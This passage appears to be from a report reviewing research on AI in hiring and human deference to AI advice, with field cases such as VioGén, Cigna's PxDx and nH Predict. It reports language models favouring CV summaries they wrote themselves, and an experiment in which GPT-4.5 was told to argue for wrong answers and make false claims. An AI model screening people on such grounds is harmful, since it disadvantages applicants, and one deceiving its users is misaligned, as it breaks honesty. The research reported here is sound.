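A filter can also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models prefer CVs that they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models came into wide use. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own summary and the original one for the same person.

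After the researchers adjusted for measures of writing quality, the five larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, which would choose its own version about 91% of the time when the two were equally well written. Writing quality is hard to measure, so the researchers also had people judge some of the pairs. The three models in that test still chose their own summaries in cases where people thought the human one was better.

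When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. "Self-preference" may therefore not be quite the right name for the effect. Applicants might get much of the benefit by using any capable model, which would put those who write their own CVs at a disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool contained five people, and each person appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model shortlisted four of the ten CVs. Without bias, it would have picked two of each type on average. CVs with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The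 paper uses "more likely" elsewhere to mean a difference in percentage points, so the exact size of this advantage is unclear.

The simulation probably overstates the effect on a real shortlist, because its two versions of each person differed only in wording, whereas real applicants also differ in their qualifications. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the CV cut the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23 and 30 points for all three models tested, though very small models may judge CVs poorly in other ways.

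A manager would have trouble noticing this bias from the shortlist. The CVs on it would read well, and the equally good applicants who wrote their own would not be there for comparison.

### AI interviews and better finalists

Strong filters can also improve hiring. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with an AI interviewer. The AI questions each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

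In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's CV and an automated CV score, and the other also saw the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had picked them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

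The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from the applicants invited to the AI interview and 35 from a control group that had no such interview. In the final human interview, 19 finalists from the invited group passed, compared with 12 from the control group. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. The effect is in the same direction as in the first experiment, but the true benefit could be much smaller than 20 points.

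The gains seem to have come from selecting different people. In the first experiment, finalists chosen with the report had lower CV scores than the other finalists, but were much more likely to have shown solid skills in the AI interview. The conventional screen, which also relied on an automated score, had been passing over capable people. It was also vulnerable to false claims on CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the AI interview showed no proficiency in a required skill they had listed. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether applicants had a skill.

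These results cover junior technical jobs, where CVs tend to be least informative. The researchers counted candidates as successful if they got another interview, and have no data on how well anyone did the job.

The AI interview also excluded applicants who did not complete it, who made up three-quarters of those invited in the second experiment (19,133 people). Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but in practice ignored them, so an optional signal worked as a hard filter. Applicants who completed the interview were more likely to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed it, which suggests that the requirement partly selected for motivation. But once the researchers accounted for CV scores and other characteristics, an applicant's predicted chance of passing did not help explain who dropped out, so many of those who did may have been as capable as those who stayed.

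The pass rate covers only finalists, so it can't be used to settle that question. The researchers estimate that the AI interview cut the recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours being interviewed.

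## Experiments on how far people follow AI recommendations

Once the tools have narrowed the field to five finalists and ranked them, the manager may or may not follow the ranking. Researchers usually study this kind of deference by giving people a task, showing them advice from an AI and recording what they decide.

### Agreement, switching and following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and finds little consensus on how to measure reliance. The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of final decisions that match the advice. *Switching* is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice.

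How often people agree with an AI tool is weak evidence of how far they defer to it. Suppose a tool and a manager each answer a yes-or-no question about every applicant without seeing each other's answers. Each is correct for 90% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent. They are then both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82% of cases even though the manager never defers to the tool.

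Switching to the AI's answer is a better measure of how far people follow it, because there is a first answer to compare with. But some people switch because the advice drew their attention to something they had missed, which is a good reason to switch. Following wrong advice looks worse, but people also make mistakes without help, so that rate needs to be compared with how often they are wrong without advice.

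In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight short professional biographies and asked them to pick the four that belonged to a given occupation, such as the surgeons in a mix of surgeons and physicians. Without help, people were right 52% to 61% of the time, depending on the occupation. Some participants saw recommendations without knowing they were random. Their choices matched 56% to 67% of the wrong recommendations, but people working alone would have made 39% to 48% of those mistakes anyway. The random advice therefore raised the rate of these mistakes by roughly 14 to 23 percentage points.

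Other participants saw recommendations from a simple model that classified biographies by the words in them and was right 78% to 87% of the time. Participants' choices matched its wrong recommendations (70% to 81%) almost as often as its correct ones (74% to 86%, as implied by the published averages). Some of the shared mistakes probably came from biographies that would mislead anyone, but participants still trusted the wrong recommendations too much and the correct ones too little, and they did worse with the model's help than the model did alone.

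*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem. Participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials, for a total of 30.5%. This imbalance is partly expected, because when most advice is correct, even random overrides will mostly reject correct advice. More tellingly, richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not detectably improve how well they told good advice from bad.

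### Biased recommendations in CV screening

In hiring, the most direct test is *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), which examined whether people correct an AI's racial bias or copy it. The analysis covers 1,526 screening tasks completed by 528 US adults recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was an attention check, from a clearly unqualified candidate whom the AI never recommended.

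The researchers used ratings from 40 other people to select work histories of similar quality for the four main candidates. With three places to fill, anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured which group got two places.

Participants did the first task without AI. In the next three, which came in random order, a simulated AI recommended the two groups equally in one, with a moderate bias in another and with a severe bias in the third. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs. With the severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper.

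The table shows how often the AI's recommendations favoured white candidates and how often people gave white candidates two of the three places, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Advice | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
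| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With neutral advice or none, people showed no significant racial preference. When the advice was severely biased, they gave two places to the group it favored in 85% to 91% of cases.

Without advice, 49.3% of people gave white candidates two places for well-paid jobs, so the 90.4% who did so with advice were not necessarily all deferring to it. The rise means that the advice changed which group came out ahead in at least 41% of cases. This is the advice's single-component influence, with "no advice" as the reference.

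The candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI lowered the quality of the employer's choices little or not at all. Advice should matter most in a near-tie, and the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI to a clearly worse candidate. But near-ties are common among finalists, and a tool that always favors the same group in them discriminates even if each choice looks reasonable. A manager filling one vacancy sees only that both recommended candidates happen to be white.

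In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". This overstates how much people resisted severe bias. Their choices fell only 9 to 15 points short of the AI's position, and severe bias still changed their choices more than moderate bias did.

The AI also influenced people who had a low opinion of it. When it severely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

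The sample was not made up of recruiters, although hiring experience did not help predict people's choices. Wilson and colleagues discarded a third of the original 2,300 tasks, 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. The effects of severe bias are so large that these exclusions probably don't explain them, but the close match between people and the AI under moderate bias is less certain.

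### Automation bias, aversion and selective adherence

Psychologists studied deference to machines long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence, including when the cue is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias largely to people directing their attention elsewhere when a machine seems to be handling something.

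*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by interviewing a weak applicant with a high score. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a strong applicant far down the list. Most of the experiments in this section measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about the applicants people miss because a tool ranked them low.

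Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) later described *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Both findings can be true because people can start with high expectations of a machine and lose confidence when they see it make mistakes. The biography experiment also shows that the same group can follow too much bad advice and reject too much good advice.

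Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) raised a third possibility, *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice that fits their stereotypes and resist advice that doesn't. Human review would then increase bias, because reviewers would correct the AI's errors only when those errors went against the stereotype.

The CV experiment offers little support for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. For well-paid jobs, advice severely biased in favour of white candidates moved people's choices by 41 points, and advice severely biased against them by 40. Participants' own racial associations and stated beliefs did not help to predict their choices. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, advice that fitted the stereotype changed choices by about 4 points on average, compared with 49 for advice that contradicted it, which is the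 reverse of selective adherence. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. But this subgroup analysis was exploratory, and people who know that a study involves race may behave differently from officials handling routine cases.

### Language models that argue for a wrong answer

Unlike older tools, a language model can argue for its recommendation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had US students answer 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They told students only that the model might not always be correct.

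In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the model argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Some saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

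| Form of advice | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust a bad advisor when they received feedback. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference, and the bad advisor's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. But feedback also made students more willing to believe a previously reliable advisor the one time it misled them.

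The hints come closest to measuring deference, because they gave no reasons. A student who switched after a hint had little to go on except that an AI had named another answer, whereas one who switched after a conversation may have found the argument convincing. Without feedback, conversations persuaded more than twice as many students as hints did, so deference probably accounts for less than half of the conversations' effect.

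Jones and colleagues had expected students' trust to grow as the model proved reliable. Trust instead started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, where students received feedback, they followed a language model 83% of the time and a human advisor 65%, which looks like algorithm appreciation.

Hiring managers rarely get feedback this clear, especially about people they turned down, so they are like the students who got no feedback. But recruitment tools aren't normally designed to mislead their users, and the students had nothing at stake.

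### What makes people defer more or less

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A manager who can accept a shortlist with one click but must write a justification to change it has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

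In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Time pressure left this rate unchanged but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, though the comparison rests on few cases and the researchers did not test it statistically. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so it can't be compared with the 90% in the CV experiment.

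People who know a task well seem to defer less to AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

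Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap. But the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52%, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Cadets paid more attention to the evidence about the advisor. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, whereas testing made little difference to the comparison group.

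The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it treats as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the aversion. The trial count is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

People who overrate their own expertise can also reject good advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

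Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which they increased it, and other research in which they reduced it by making the AI's answer easy to check. In a hiring tool's explanation, a manager can verify "managed a budget of £2m, page 2 of CV" in seconds, whereas "strong leadership potential" may sound just as persuasive but offers nothing to check. Raees and Papangelis's review found no clear effect on appropriate reliance from explanations based on examples or on the features behind a prediction, or from showing the AI's uncertainty.

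Large errors are easier to catch, provided people know enough to recognise them. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students first talked with the model about a question they had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with them, it won 84% of the arguments if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final questions, which students were unsure about, the model won no more often when it was right, so people are worst at spotting bad advice on the questions where they most want help.

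People can find it harder to catch a tool's remaining errors when the tool is usually accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior checks an adviser's work less when the adviser is better.

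### Judging first and other remedies

The best-known remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it forces people to think about the case. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries had less influence when people saw them after other evidence.

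But 20 of the 22 experiments in that review asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, because researchers need a first answer to measure switching. Deciding first is also the main remedy for deference, so deference may be higher in workplaces where the recommendation is on the screen from the start, as it was in the CV experiment.

Judging applicants before seeing the AI's scores also takes time, and employers often buy these tools to save time. A manager can reasonably rank five finalists this way, but not 1,000 applicants.

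Another way to avoid over-reliance is to hide the AI's answer and use AI only for parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Breaking the question into smaller ones, without showing the model's answers, removed this imbalance. But when the model was right, people's accuracy was 25.1 points lower than when they saw the two answers. When the model was wrong, accuracy did not differ detectably between the two kinds of help.

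Wilson and colleagues tested a remedy aimed specifically at bias. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before screening CVs. For well-paid jobs, they favoured Black or Hispanic candidates about 13 percentage points more often than people who took the test afterwards. Many employers already use such tests in training, so this would be easy to adopt. But the evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

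Guided reflection may help too. Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with an explanation of the AI's output, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

### Advice from several AIs

*Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions examines a single prediction that a person accepts or overrides. But a hiring manager at the end of a pipeline has received a ranking, a summary and a score, which may all favor the same candidate.

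Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) come closer to that situation in *More Isn't Always Better*. They asked crowd workers in Japan to make 50 predictions each about people's incomes, reoffending or willingness to go on a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first answers.

The next table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, or from the majority view if there were three AIs. Each cell shows how often people switched when the advice was right, followed by how often they switched when it was wrong.

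| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs, all agreeing | Three AIs, split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% |
| Dating | 42% / 44% | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% |

People were much more likely to change their answer when the AI panel was unanimous, whether the panel was right or wrong. On the income task, they gave up a correct answer 79% of the time when three AIs agreed on the wrong one, compared with 40% when one of the three dissented. The number of AIs mattered much less than whether they agreed. These figures come from about 30 people per task, so the small differences between the effects of right and wrong advice are unreliable, but the effect of unanimity appeared in all three tasks.

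Giving more weight to a unanimous panel makes sense if its members reach their conclusions independently. The AIs in this experiment were closely related models built from the same 500 training cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been. The tools in a hiring pipeline may be even less independent. If the summarising tool leaves out a candidate's main achievement and the scoring tool works from that summary, the poor summary and the low score look like two separate reasons to reject the candidate, though both come from the same omission.

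In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, none of the AIs used another's output. Participants saw the same facts about each person as the AIs did, just as participants in the CV experiment could read the CVs. A manager who relies on AI-written summaries and criteria has no independent view of the candidates. If that manager ranks the finalists before seeing the scores and then keeps the ranking, a standard experiment would record no deference, even if the earlier tools had determined the ranking.

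## How often professionals override AI advice at work

Unlike participants in the experiments, who had little at stake and no queue of cases waiting, police officers, caseworkers and insurers' doctors decide real cases with limited time and a supervisor. The usual measure of how they treat AI advice is the *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations they do not follow. In the cases below, the known rates range from under 1% to about a third, and two of the most heavily criticised tools have no public rate. Several of these tools are much simpler than today's AI, but their users also have the power to change a machine's answer and must decide whether to do so.

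### Unemployment profiles in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. Staff had to choose from set answers, even though the questions sounded open. There were 22 options for a person's main obstacle to finding work, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

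A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and left them with no right of appeal.

Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Its researchers listed lack of time and fear of supervisors among the reasons. The rate could also be that low if the tool were very accurate, but *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, questions whether the model was statistically sound.

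The rate may also understate how much discretion staff used, because the same employee typed in the answers and could change the profile. An employee who thought a person deserved more help could pick whichever of the 22 obstacles gave the better score, and the case would count as full agreement with the software.

### Domestic-violence risk in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software returns a risk level, from negligible to extreme, that guides the protection she gets. Officers may overrule it, but they keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit. Spanish officials gave the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm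 told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Judges can also use the score when they consider restraining orders, so an officer's decision to accept it can affect the judge's decision.

A low score can have terrible consequences. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of these homicides, and The New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

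The share of homicides in the bottom two risk levels, 56%, doesn't show how well the tool works, because it depends on how many women get low scores. If 90% of all women assessed were in those levels, 56% would mean that women with low scores were killed at a lower rate than the rest. Spain's Interior Ministry reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, so an officer who accepts a low score will usually see no new report. However, some women don't report again, and police protection may have prevented some attacks.

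AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the system's performance as reasonable but adds that some officers rely on it blindly and few have training in gender-based violence. The 95% acceptance rate is consistent with both reasonable performance and blind reliance. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness.

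### Claims review at US health insurers

PxDx, a system at the US insurer Cigna, is a list of tests and treatments paired with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for them, not a model that learns from data. Software flags any claim that doesn't match the list. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flag is formally advisory.

In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal Cigna documents from 2022. Over two months, Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches, and one doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

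Cigna called this description incorrect and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but does not prevent care. Although 1.2 seconds leaves doctors little time to find a reason to disagree, the override rate is unknown because the documents count only denials, not the flagged claims that doctors approved.

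One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, spent months contesting a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer later found that the test had been necessary. Other patients sued Cigna, whose *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that PxDx played no part in two of the plaintiffs' denials. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to ask for more time, so the claim that the doctors did no real review remains an allegation.

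nH Predict is closer to what people usually mean by AI. It compares an older patient leaving hospital with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days of nursing-home care the patient will need. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses it for private insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans.

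According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), around 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients' progress and can approve further coverage but can't deny it. The company says that only the roughly 122 physicians can deny coverage, and that they judge each case individually without relying on nH Predict.

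Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reviewed internal documents and interviewed former staff at naviHealth. In 2022, the company told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One coordinator was handling 27 patients and had handled 40 in a recent week. When staff complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said the target was one of several measures and that managers did not apply it to individual patients.

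Even on UnitedHealth's account, the prediction can affect coverage when the physician deciding the case doesn't look at it, because coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, but would probably have kept it for at least another week if the review had been on day 25.

There is also evidence that physicians sometimes did look at the algorithm's predictions. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, aged 85, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth physician cited that figure when deciding that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

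*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The staff did not establish that automation caused the rise. The figures cover requests for admission, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about how long patients can stay.

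Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the often-quoted "90% error rate" comes from their complaint and refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. PBS reported the same percentage for US health insurance denials in general in 2021, so the low rate may not be specific to nH Predict. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and use but left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions (*Order*, 2026). Expert reports and the decision on a class action were still to come in August (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

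### Judges and caseworkers who often disagree

Other professionals often depart from AI advice. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges a risk score to help them identify people convicted of nonviolent offences who could safely avoid prison. The judges knew the whole case and were free to ignore the score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Stevenson and Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk, and they seemed to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

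Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so the judges weren't necessarily correcting mistakes. A decision-maker can accept a prediction as accurate and still reject the recommendation, because the law requires them to consider more than the prediction.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, came closer to measuring influence. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before setting the conditions for releasing someone after an arrest. On average, seeing the assessment made little difference to the decisions, which an override rate alone couldn't have shown. The study covers one county and a tool that scores a few facts about a person's record, so it provides little evidence about a tool that writes the file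 the judge reads.

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that other researchers had used the county's data and found that staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time.

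The screeners had heard or read the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. Their access to this information probably explains much of the difference from PxDx, where doctors reportedly saw no patient records. It also suggests that the result wouldn't apply to a hiring manager who sees only an AI-written summary of an applicant.

### Language models in government

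There is less field data on language models. In early 2025, an engineer at DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, used a language model to label Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. In *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) found that it had labelled more than 2,000. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

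The engineer said that department staff reviewed the list and that nobody should simply follow the code's output. The reporters could confirm about two dozen cancellations among the labelled contracts. They could not see all the department's decisions, and the department may not have finished its reviews, so the override rate may be lower than the nearly 99% implied by that count.

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews has no override rate because it doesn't make recommendations. Counting overrides therefore wouldn't reveal whether an official relied on every summary without opening a transcript.

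### Why staff agree when they have doubts

A reviewer can follow advice they think is wrong without any automation bias. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it takes extra work, which costs the reviewer *c*. A mistaken override brings blame *b*ₒ, and a mistaken acceptance brings blame *b*ₐ. A reviewer who wants to minimise their own trouble overrides only if

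*p* × *b*ₐ > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b*ₒ,

which is the same as

*p* > (*c* + *b*ₒ) / (*b*ₐ + *b*ₒ).

If a reviewer gets 10 units of blame for either accepting wrong advice or overriding correct advice, and overriding takes no extra work, they override whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If overriding also requires a written justification, which the reviewer minds as much as 2 units of blame, they override only when the advice is more than 60% likely to be wrong. If the blame for overriding correct advice then rises to 30, because the reviewer went against the system, the threshold becomes 80%, so they would accept advice they consider 75% likely to be wrong.

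Employers can ask professionals to justify overrides in order to keep a record and discourage careless ones. Requiring a short reason for acceptances too would remove much of the incentive to agree with the AI, but it would add paperwork.

Targets can have the same effect as blame. naviHealth measured its 1% target across all of a coordinator's patients. If the algorithm allots ten patients 100 days in total, they can stay 101 days between them. When one patient needs five extra days, the other nine have to leave a total of four days early for the coordinator to meet the target. The target doesn't apply to any individual patient, but each extension uses up time that the coordinator may want for someone else. At Cigna, medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

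Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If mistaken denials are discovered at that rate, the expected blame for accepting bad advice falls from 10 to 0.5. With *c* at 2 and *b*ₒ at 10, the threshold is 12/10.5, or 114%, so the reviewer would never override, even when certain that the advice was wrong.

In other jobs, fear of blame can push people towards caution rather than towards following the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes how judges there sometimes have to choose between their own view of a woman's risk and the score from the police and their algorithm. A judge who refuses protection despite a high score will struggle to justify it if the woman is attacked, while granting protection despite a low score is much safer for the judge.

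Over time, people may also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI advice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

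### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them, a rate of 5%.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 48 | 3 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 14 | 104 | 250 |

A regulator who saw only the 5% override rate couldn't tell the three offices apart. Office A has a good tool and attentive staff. Office B has the same tool, but its staff's overrides are no better than random, and the office makes more wrong decisions than the tool would have made alone. Office C makes the most mistakes, even though every override there is correct, because its tool is poor and the staff miss most of the tool's errors.

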